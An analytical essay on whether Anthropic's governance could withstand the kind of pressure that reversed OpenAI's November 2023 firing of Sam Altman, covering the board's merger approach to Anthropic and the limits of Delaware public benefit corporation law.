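# Would Anthropic's governance hold? The questions raised by the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

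## How OpenAI's board lost, and the two questions this raised about Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both build large AI models. The founders of both companies believed that advanced AI could do severe harm, and they adopted unusual legal structures so that investors alone could not decide how to handle the danger. OpenAI's structure failed publicly in November 2023, when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. Anthropic had announced the last piece of its structure only two months earlier. Its investors and customers, and people worried about AI, began asking how that structure would work under the same pressure.

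Many of the people who were worried belonged to the safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders, writers and organisations whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. Some of its members worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

A company's board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors, who owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its stockholders. Directors who ruin the company for some other goal can expect stockholders to vote them out or sue.

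OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no stockholders. Its stated mission was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, should benefit all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. To raise the money, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees but would be controlled by the nonprofit's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

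This gave the board unusual freedom. Its directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, as Time pointed out in May 2024, and investors could not vote to replace them. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat. A bare majority of the directors could remove the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 four of the six directors voted to fire Altman, and none voted against. The four were Toner; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman, and he quit the same day in protest. In its public notice, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for firing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

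The directors had more evidence than that. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The directors did not publish it. Sutskever gave this sworn testimony in October 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, later brought against OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the firing only after it happened and testified at the 2026 trial that he could not get clear answers about it from the board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

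*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that by Saturday Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for people leaving OpenAI. OpenAI's executives had also turned against the board. Mira Murati, whom the directors had named interim chief executive the day before, was among those pressing them to resign. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reported that the directors agreed in principle to step down and then held off. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

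On Sunday the directors hired Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, to run OpenAI. They had also approached Anthropic's leaders about a merger. Microsoft (2023) responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join it to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, now including Sutskever, signed a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for them all.

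*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported on Tuesday 21 November that the directors were still holding out, ready to test whether employees would really quit, while venture investors explored legal action. The directors settled late that night, and Altman came back as chief executive. The following week OpenAI announced the new board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, who kept his seat while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost theirs. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

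When shown his messages at the trial, Nadella acknowledged that he had vetoed some proposed replacement directors and approved others. Taylor testified that, technically, the outgoing board had appointed the new one.

### What moved the directors

Taylor's technicality matters because no court, regulator or investor vote removed anyone. The directors held full legal power from the Friday through the Tuesday, and they used it to give up their seats. Three things pressured them to do so: a partner that supplied OpenAI's money and computing, employees who were free to leave together, and the valuable equity those employees held.

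Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI because OpenAI depended on computing that Microsoft supplied in instalments. Microsoft had committed $13 billion over three deals, along with custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). The largest deal, for $10 billion, dated from 2023, and little of it had arrived as cash. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, reported during the crisis that a significant part came in instalments, as cloud computing. OpenAI could not train or run its models for long without those instalments. Microsoft was less exposed because its licence let it use OpenAI's technology, and Nadella told the court that it would have kept this right even if OpenAI had imploded. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, judged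 on the Sunday that Microsoft had far more leverage than any other backer, even without a board seat. Nadella probably did not need to threaten openly to cut OpenAI off, and his public statements that week instead promised to keep the partnership going.

The employees' power is easier to trace. An AI laboratory has little left without its researchers, and California does not enforce most noncompete agreements. A board is usually protected by the risk that each employee takes in walking out, since someone who resigns alone loses a salary and changes nothing. Microsoft's offer to hire everybody removed most of that risk. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors, because it made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Her testimony is the best evidence of why the board gave in, since she had every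 reason to hold out. Sutskever's account is consistent with hers. He told the court that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to bring Altman back a "Hail Mary". Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, also concluded within days of the settlement that OpenAI could not withstand the exodus.

The role of equity is harder to establish. When the board fired Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was close to finishing a deal to buy shares from OpenAI employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in doubt. After Altman returned, the deal was back on, for up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI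 Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. So employees who had signed papers putting the mission ahead of their stakes stood to lose a great deal of money within weeks if the directors held firm. Those papers could protect the board against a lawsuit, but they could not stop employees from leaving. The timing shows a motive but does not prove that it was why anyone signed the employees' letter. Employees had other reasons to sign, including loyalty to Altman and anger at a firing that nobody would explain, and Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his own equity.

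A rival explanation is that the board lost because it acted clumsily. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Much of his memo rested on screenshots and stories from Murati that he had not checked with the other people involved. He said the episode taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. Nadella called the whole business "amateur city". On this view, a board that had gathered its evidence properly, warned its main partner and explained its reasons to staff might have kept enough of them to survive.

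That may well be right about the staff, but it explains less about the board's position with Microsoft. Even a careful board would have been running a company on Microsoft's computers, against the wishes of a partner with $13 billion at stake. Most likely, the directors' mistakes cost them their employees' sympathy, and the three levers then cost them control in less than a week. This matters for any other company that hopes to do better, because better directors might avoid those mistakes but would not, by themselves, make the company less dependent on others.

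### Anthropic, and two opposite worries

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president for research and had written most of the statement of principles that commits OpenAI to developing AI safely. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had been vice president of safety and policy. *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (Colvin and Robison, 2023) traced the founders' split from OpenAI to disagreements over its partnership with Microsoft, including a fear that commercial concerns were crowding out the mission. The founders also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by careful analysis how to do the most good. The AI safety community has drawn many of its members and much of its money from that movement.

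Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no nonprofit above it. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns, and its board answers to stockholders. In September 2023 the company announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

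When OpenAI's board fired Altman two months later, more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic, presumably looking for a more stable supplier, according to a report in The Information that Colvin and Robison cite. Time reported that over Thanksgiving, Anthropic's own investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. They wanted to know whether a few directors with no financial stake could destroy the company within days.

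Israel told all of them that it could not, partly because every Anthropic director, including those the Trust elects, owes fiduciary duties to the stockholders. Time concluded that directors with those duties probably could not do anything as drastic as what OpenAI's board had done. Amodei similarly said that Anthropic's checks and balances made a repeat "much harder".

The argument is sound up to a point. Directors with ordinary fiduciary duties often fire chief executives, and a board that believed its chief executive was lying to it would have good grounds under any company's rules. But the duty makes it much harder to take the position Toner took with the executives, that destroying the company might be the right way to serve the mission. Toner could say this because nobody at OpenAI was owed a profit, whereas a director of Anthropic would have to answer to the stockholders.

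Israel's reassurance is bad news for anyone whose main fear is dangerous AI. If the directors cannot set the stockholders' interests aside when it counts, the safeguards may be weakest in the situation the founders designed them for. Time also raised this concern, asking whether Anthropic's structure would hold against Amazon and Google, which had by then invested some $6 billion between them. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit research group, said Anthropic's priority was to keep up at the frontier. When funds ran short, he said, the directors' duty to stockholders would push them towards a deal with a large technology company, whatever conditions came attached. Colson thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but still nowhere near good enough for developing artificial general intelligence. Toner and McCauley, writing in The Economist after leaving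 OpenAI's board, argued more generally that self-regulation by AI companies would prove unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives", and that governments had to step in.

The two worries conflict because a board that can refuse its investors something they badly want can also cost them their money. Anthropic's answer amounts to a claim that there is a middle ground, in which directors can hold back a model they think unsafe but cannot destroy the company. Israel described the aim in similar terms, saying the founders did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model they were unsure about. Such a middle ground is possible in principle, since delaying a product costs stockholders far less than losing the company does. How wide it is depends on what the law lets directors do for a public purpose, who picks them, and who can change the rules.

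Israel's answer also doesn't fully address Colson's concern. It covers what directors may lawfully do, but OpenAI's directors acted within their legal powers throughout. They lost because of pressure from a supplier and from employees, which Anthropic's directors could also face. Anthropic's funding in 2023 came largely from Amazon and Google, and its deal with Amazon made Amazon's cloud business its main supplier of computing.

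## The OpenAI board's approach to Anthropic's leaders

OpenAI's directors approached Dario Amodei, among others, about replacing Altman, and they also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Neither happened, but the contact could count for or against trusting Anthropic. Directors who had just removed a chief executive for dishonesty were apparently willing to give Amodei the job, but Anthropic's founders had fallen out with Altman and stood to gain a great deal if he went. How to weigh these facts depends partly on who started the conversation and how seriously each side took it, and the participants disagree about both.

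### What reporters learned in 2023

The technology news site The Information first reported the approach on Monday 20 November 2023, citing one person with direct knowledge. According to this person, the board approached Amodei after firing Altman the previous Friday, and raised a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to take the job. Amodei quickly turned the job down because of his position at Anthropic. The site could not establish whether the merger idea led to serious discussion.

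Reuters followed the next day with *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, by Dastin and Dugar. Two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger. OpenAI would not comment, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors, did not immediately respond.

The first version rests on three anonymous people, two of whom had only heard about the approach from others. The public doesn't know which company they were close to. Someone close to Anthropic would have had a reason to stress how quickly Amodei refused, since its staff and investors would have wanted to hear that he was staying.

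The Information reported that week that Amodei was one of at least four executives the board had approached about the job. The others were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub; Alex Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies; and Emmett Shear, who accepted.

### Sutskever's account under oath

A much fuller account became public in November 2025, in the transcript of Sutskever's sworn pretrial deposition in Musk's lawsuit. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked the questions about Anthropic.

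Eddy first asked whether any director had been contacted by Anthropic in November 2023. Sutskever replied that he had "heard speculation" but nothing definitive. She then asked whether he knew of a proposal to merge the companies, and he said he did. He first dated it to Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, then said it might have been Sunday, but he was sure it was not Monday.

Sutskever recalled that Helen Toner told the other directors on a board call about a proposal for Anthropic "to be merged with OpenAI and take over its leadership". He said a call with Anthropic's leaders followed, which he joined with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. He recalled Anthropic's side "expressing their excitement about it" and raising practical challenges.

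Sutskever was "very unhappy about it". When Eddy pressed him for a reason, he said only, "I just didn't want to." He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", then softened this to "at the very least, none were unsupportive". He could not say definitely whether anybody had argued for the merger, but Toner had struck him as the most supportive. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly" and stopped because of obstacles that Anthropic had raised, but he did not know what they were.

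Some coverage made this sound more certain than it was. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* reported that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. He actually testified that he didn't know whether Toner had reached out to Anthropic or Anthropic to Toner. His next sentence began "But they reached out with a proposal", where "they" most naturally means Anthropic. The pronoun is weak evidence, especially since he had just said he didn't know who contacted whom.

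Sutskever's account and the 2023 reports differ most on how interested Anthropic was. According to the reports, Amodei declined both the job and the merger, while Sutskever described excitement that gave way to practical difficulties. These may be two descriptions of the same short conversation. If Amodei refused the job because he already had one at Anthropic, a merger would have met his objection by letting him lead both companies. The Information's source described the merger as part of the effort to recruit him. Anthropic's leaders could have liked the idea at first and still turned it down once they thought about how to do it. This is the simplest explanation that fits both accounts, but nobody has testified to that sequence.

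Sutskever is the only person on the call who has publicly described it in any detail, and he did so under oath, so he is a better source than three unnamed people. But he was speaking almost two years later, and he answered many other questions that day by saying he did not remember. He also had a stake in how the lawsuit turned out for OpenAI. He held $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, according to techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), and he told Musk's lawyer that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

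Sutskever may also not have known much of what his fellow directors were doing. At the trial in May 2026, he said that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and his colleagues, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

### Toner's denial, and what the trial added

Soon after the transcript came out, Toner called this part of Sutskever's account false in a social media post, which Marketing AI Institute quoted. She said she was not the one who had made the call between the board and Anthropic happen, and she disagreed with his recollection that the other directors had supported a merger.

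The first half of the denial corrects the headlines more than Sutskever's account, since he had not claimed to know who arranged the call. It also confirms that there was a call. The second half does contradict him, because two people who sat on the same four-member board remember its mood differently.

The jury in Oakland watched a recorded deposition in which Toner said that the board had discussed merging with Anthropic and also making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, quoted her as describing "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", but their short entry doesn't make clear whether she meant the merger or the appointment.

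Sutskever hated the idea and could easily have heard his colleagues' willingness to discuss it as support, while a colleague who had only wanted to keep options open would later honestly deny having supported it. This probably explains most of the disagreement.

The directors were in a difficult position because the people they were counting on would not stay. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an AI-generated summary of an AOL article, Toner described a late-night call, held while the whole executive team was threatening to resign, about a merger in which Amodei would have led OpenAI. Tasha McCauley testified that Mira Murati, whom the board had expected to steady the company as interim chief executive, got cold feet after employees revolted. The AI-generated summary is weak evidence for the details, but its timing agrees with Sutskever's account, and OpenAI's executives were pressing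 the board to resign by the Saturday.

On this account, the call to Anthropic was an emergency measure, which counts against the idea that the directors fired Altman to give OpenAI to Anthropic. If they had planned that, they would presumably have consulted Amodei beforehand and learned about the obstacles in time.

Sutskever repeated the core of his story in person on 11 May 2026. Reuters reported that he confirmed the remaining directors had met Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and said he was "not excited" about merging with another company. Reuters did not report him saying who made the first move. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not help resolve the questions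 about the Anthropic call.

The trial did not settle who called whom. If Toner is right that she did not arrange the call, the remaining candidates are D'Angelo, McCauley, someone at Anthropic and a go-between. Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei appears to have given a public account.

OpenAI's side most likely made the first approach. The one source with direct knowledge said so within three days, and the directors were also approaching other candidates. But Sutskever's loose phrasing suggests the opposite, and an on-the-record statement from D'Angelo or either Amodei would be stronger evidence than these inferences.

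### The earlier attempt to remove Altman

People care about the question partly because Anthropic's founders had a history with Altman. In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the programmer Willison (2023) highlighted a passage about Anthropic's origins from a New York Times article published during the crisis. The Times reported that a senior scientist who left OpenAI to form Anthropic, evidently Dario Amodei, had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. When that failed, they left, according to three people familiar with the attempt. The Times dated the departure to 2021, but Dastin and Dugar dated it to 2020, as did The Information in its report on the deposition.

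This is compatible with the usual story, in which the founders left because they thought OpenAI was commercialising its technology too fast, since people who believe a chief executive is steering a company wrongly often try to replace him before they resign. But it means that the founders' quarrel was with Altman personally as well as with OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

*OpenAI #16*, a post on thezvi's blog, discusses an account in which Amodei presented Altman with a ranked list of safety demands. One was to preserve the "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's statement of principles. The clause committed OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-minded project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

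In November 2023, OpenAI's directors were more likely looking for anybody who could keep the company running than acting on that pledge. Their proposal oddly resembles the pledge, since OpenAI would have joined a rival whose leaders made safety their selling point. But neither company was obviously close to artificial general intelligence at the time, and no director is known to have cited the clause.

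Sutskever's memo to the independent directors also covered this period. One section accused Altman of setting people against each other, with examples including "Daniela versus Mira" and "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". According to the memo, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired, and Altman had not taken a firm position. Sutskever told Eddy that he did not know Amodei's conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

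He gave no reason for being so unhappy about the merger, but an earlier conflict may explain it. According to his own memo, he had opposed Anthropic's leaders three years earlier in a struggle over who would run research. The merger would have put them in charge.

The memo also limits what the Times report can prove about Altman. The two groups of senior people who concluded, years apart, that he should go were not fully independent, because Sutskever used the Amodeis' quarrels as part of his own case and got the "Daniela versus Mira" example from Murati. But the earlier attempt to remove him shows that serious complaints about Altman reached OpenAI's board well before 2023, and that the board of the time left him in place.

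### Did Anthropic have a hand in the firing?

Eddy's questions suggested a less friendly interpretation. She asked Sutskever whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and he had "vague knowledge" of this. She asked whether Holden Karnofsky, who was linked to the same funder, was married to Daniela Amodei, and he said yes. She also brought up an article criticising OpenAI that Toner had published in October 2023, weeks before the firing. Sutskever remembered that it praised Anthropic. He had found it a strange thing for an OpenAI director to write, "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at one point had supported removing Toner from the board or asking her to leave.

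OpenAI had a clear interest in presenting the firing as the work of a rival's friends, but the connections were real. People in the AI safety community often share funders, friends and employers, and a director who knew Anthropic's leaders and admired their work was more likely to think of them in an emergency. Toner's willingness to consider Amodei is therefore some evidence about him, but weaker evidence than the same view from a stranger who had compared several companies.

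Sutskever's own testimony is evidence against the theory that the firing was a plot to bring about a merger. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came after a run of departures from the board. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he collected it mostly from Murati. Events inside OpenAI explain each of these steps. Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, then opposed the merger, which would be strange if the firing had been meant to bring one about. The only remaining support for the theory is speculation that Sutskever said he had heard.

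### Whether investors could have blocked a merger

Marketing AI Institute suggested that the "practical obstacles" were probably the complicated agreements that both companies had with their investors. This is a reasonable guess, but it leaves open what the investors could have stopped.

OpenAI's investors could have done little about the job offer. According to Field and Lopatto, Toner testified that the directors had fired Altman without input from Microsoft or any other investor, so the directors could presumably have hired Amodei the same way. But Amodei would have had to leave Anthropic, which he had co-founded, or run two direct competitors at once, which US antitrust law generally forbids.

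A merger would have needed far more people to agree. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger ordinarily requires approval by the board and then by holders of a majority of the voting shares. Startup investors also commonly negotiate a separate right to veto a merger or sale. OpenAI's size would have made stockholder approval hard to avoid. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had recently been seeking a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, while OpenAI's stood at $80 billion to $90 billion. Anthropic could hardly have paid for a company three or four times its size without issuing a very large amount of new stock, and its stockholders would have expected a vote on that.

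It is less clear whether they would have voted no. Anthropic's biggest backers, Amazon and Google, might have been delighted to see its leaders take over OpenAI, the market leader, while it was weak.

Microsoft had much more reason to object. The Decoder pointed out that a merger would be complicated for Microsoft because Anthropic's backers included Amazon and Google, its two main rivals in cloud computing. None of these accounts reports whether Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI gave it a veto over a merger. Even without a veto, Microsoft could have made the merged company unworkable, because it supplied OpenAI's computing.

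The directors also had too little time to complete a merger. In the United States, companies planning a merger of this size must notify the antitrust authorities and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. OpenAI's crisis lasted five days. At most, the directors could have announced an intention to merge and put Amodei in charge in the meantime, while almost the whole staff was demanding Altman's return. Employees who were ready to leave for Microsoft might not have stayed to work for a competitor's chief executive.

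Investors could probably have stopped a merger by withholding their consent, or at least delayed it until it was useless, but OpenAI's staff would likely have stopped it sooner, just as they forced the board to take Altman back.

### What the approach says about Anthropic

The approach is best read as limited evidence about whom some of the directors would trust with OpenAI. Toner confirmed that she thought it worth considering, while Sutskever was opposed. D'Angelo's and McCauley's views are known mainly from Sutskever's memory, which Toner disputes. The board also approached Friedman and Wang, neither of whom was known for work on AI safety, so it cannot have been looking only for a reputation for caution.

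Anthropic was also attractive because it already employed people who knew how to build models like OpenAI's. OpenAI's executives were threatening to leave, and a merger would have given the board a replacement team as well as a replacement chief executive. That would have appealed to a desperate board whatever it thought of Anthropic's principles. Still, The Information reasonably observed that Amodei made sense given the board's divisions over safety. He had left OpenAI over worries much like the board's. People in the safety community who already thought well of him could fairly count the approach slightly in his favour.

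The board's approach to Anthropic's leaders is very little evidence about Anthropic's legal structure. In the published parts of their testimony about the merger, neither Sutskever nor Toner mentioned the Trust or Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. The directors were considering Amodei and his colleagues as people. Their endorsement is of limited use in judging Anthropic's safeguards, which exist for the case in which the people in charge turn out to be wrong, change, or are replaced.

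OpenAI's directors ought to have been the first to see this, since an earlier board had heard complaints about Altman and kept him. Sutskever came out of the experience doubting that good character could be relied on. Asked who would end up in charge of artificial general intelligence, he testified that, with very few exceptions, it would probably be someone skilled at using power, and that choosing such a person would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He was speaking generally, and said it was still worth trying for someone better.

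The talks also ended too early to test Anthropic's governance. A firm merger proposal would have had to go through its board and stockholders, and would have shown whether the Trust had any influence over a decision that large. The public record does not show whether the Amodeis told the trustees about the call, or what the Amodeis would have been obliged to do if the trustees had objected.

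## What public benefit status allows, and who can enforce it

When Brian Israel reassured investors in November 2023, he relied partly on the duties that Anthropic's directors owe to stockholders. Those duties are looser in a public benefit corporation than in an ordinary company. This makes it easier for directors to hold back a dangerous model, but it also gives investors less protection from losing money over that decision.

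Because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, the rules come from a short part of that state's corporation law, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

### The duty to balance

Section 365 of the code requires the board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, is the public document that sets out a company's purpose, share classes and voting rules. Section 365 doesn't assign weights to the three interests, set a minimum for profit or the public benefit, or establish which of those two takes priority when they conflict.

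The duty is easy to satisfy, because the directors' decision need only be informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Anthropic's researchers report that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, but they aren't sure. The board could spend six months on further tests and lose customers to a rival, or release the model with safeguards it considers adequate. If the directors studied the evidence and had no conflict of interest, a court would very probably uphold either decision.

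Owning stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, so a director with a fortune in Anthropic shares can be legally disinterested when voting on a release that would raise the share price. The code also protects directors from paying damages for a bad balance. Delaware allows a company to excuse its directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Since 2020, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict has not counted as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Before then, this rule applied only if a company wrote it into its charter.

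Courts also defer heavily to directors of ordinary companies, and the main difference is in the reasons a board can give. An ordinary board that delays a product for safety should be able to explain how the delay serves stockholders in the long run, which is often easy because dangerous products are bad for business. Anthropic's board can justify a delay by its benefit to humanity, even if stockholders never get their money back.

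This makes Israel's answer to investors weaker than it sounded. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a researcher there, conclude that the standard duties of public benefit corporations let directors subordinate investors' interests to the mission, with no minimum weight for profits. Their reading fits the text. Directors might well lose in court if they wiped out the company in a weekend without examining the alternatives, because their decision would not be informed, but they would be hard to beat if they gave up a very profitable product after weeks of careful study. Investors worried about the second kind of decision would do better to rely on their votes than on a lawsuit.

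### Who can sue

Someone who thinks Anthropic has neglected humanity's long-term benefit cannot sue its directors for it. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Victims of a specific harm might have an ordinary claim against the company, but not one for the directors' failure to balance the public benefit against other interests. Israel told Time that he knew of no way for the public to enforce the mission in court.

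This part of the code doesn't give any public official the job of enforcement either. OpenAI is different because it began as a nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can still step in if the foundation that controls it strays from its mission, though Fried and Reiter doubt that either office has the will or the means. They cite Roberto Tallarita, another Harvard law professor, who argued in 2024 that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly.

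That leaves only stockholders with a large enough stake. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, the day before they began trading (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The Associated Press reported that the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, so a 2% stake was worth about $35 billion, or 17,500 times the $2 million. While Anthropic was private, only its largest holders could have met the ownership test for suing. Now 241 people with 100 shares each could meet it together, and they will need fewer shares if the price rises, because the test uses the market value on the day of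 the suit.

So although the listing exposes Anthropic to more investors who want profits, it also lets a charitable foundation or a group of worried employees sue the board. A hedge fund that thinks the board cares too much about safety can sue too, because neglecting stockholders is also a failure to balance. A hedge fund can find $2 million more easily than most worried citizens can.

The Delaware legislature tightened this section in 2020. The older version, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. A stockholder with a single share could therefore have argued that the threshold did not apply to a suit brought in their own name. The current section applies the threshold to every type of suit.

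Plaintiffs who meet the threshold still have a hard case. In a derivative suit, they must normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so activists cannot buy shares after a bad release to sue over it. They would then have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict, or made a decision no sensible person would make. Fried and Reiter expect that mission-minded stockholders who sued would struggle. There has been very little public litigation over the purposes of public benefit corporations, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

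Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and the company needs no outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Anthropic has gone beyond that minimum. It published its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, promised a new one every year, and gave the Trust space for a closing commentary. It measures itself against five goals, including that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" and that AI's benefits reach everyone. Most of these goals depend on the state of the whole world, and Daniela Amodei acknowledges in the foreword that Anthropic can reach some of them only with others' help. A stockholder could hardly use such goals to prove that the board had failed in its duty to balance competing interests. A goal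 such as a minimum testing period before each release would be easier to check. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported a similar concern from experts, who thought the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

### What vote would end the status

A company can stop being a public benefit corporation by amending its charter. When Delaware created this corporate form in 2013, it required two-thirds of the stock to approve such an amendment, or a merger that would have the same effect. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* removed that requirement in 2020. Under the ordinary rules that now apply, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

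The act was meant to make the form more attractive. Under the old rules, companies also needed a supermajority to adopt it, and stockholders who objected could demand a buyout at a price set by a court. Veeva Systems, a publicly traded software company, converted in 2021. But the act also made the status easier to abandon. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so the two-thirds rule never protected its mission.

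Under the ordinary rules, the co-founders could now supply the stockholder majority, because they hold 50.1% of general votes. The board would still have to propose the amendment, and the Trust elects most of the board. A hostile investor would have to persuade both the co-founders and the board to end the public benefit status, but this protection comes entirely from Anthropic's own share structure rather than from the public benefit form.

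### How Anthropic words its purpose

The law lets each company name its own public benefit. Anthropic is publicly known to have changed the wording of its own once. Willison (2026) compared charters that Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 the purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". In every later charter up to 2024, the ending was instead "for the long term benefit of humanity".

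That was still the purpose when Anthropic went public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus that a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public, uses the same words with minor changes in grammar and punctuation.

The newer wording is slightly better for a cautious board, because a risky model could count as a technological improvement and still be bad for humanity in the long term. But both versions treat developing advanced AI as part of the purpose, and their only reference to safety is the word "responsibly". Directors could cite that word to justify no longer building stronger models, or cite "develop" to justify keeping up with rivals. The charter doesn't help them choose because, as Fried and Reiter point out, it gives no specific instructions for weighing the mission against stockholders' interests.

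Since OpenAI reorganised in 2025, its operating company has also been a public benefit corporation, but its charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security. On paper, OpenAI's directors now have a stricter safety rule than Anthropic's. Anthropic could have adopted a similar rule. Such a rule would not stop pressure from staff or suppliers, but directors could no longer excuse a decision by saying they had to weigh safety against returns.

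### Whether the form is worth much

Israel was close to right in practice when he described public benefit status to Time as "a flexibility, not a mandate". Read literally, the code does impose a mandate, since under it the board "shall" balance the three interests, and Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it is required to do so. But only the company's stockholders can enforce the requirement, and the standard is so lenient that a board would have to behave very badly to break it. The status mostly protects directors who want to be careful and does little to make others careful.

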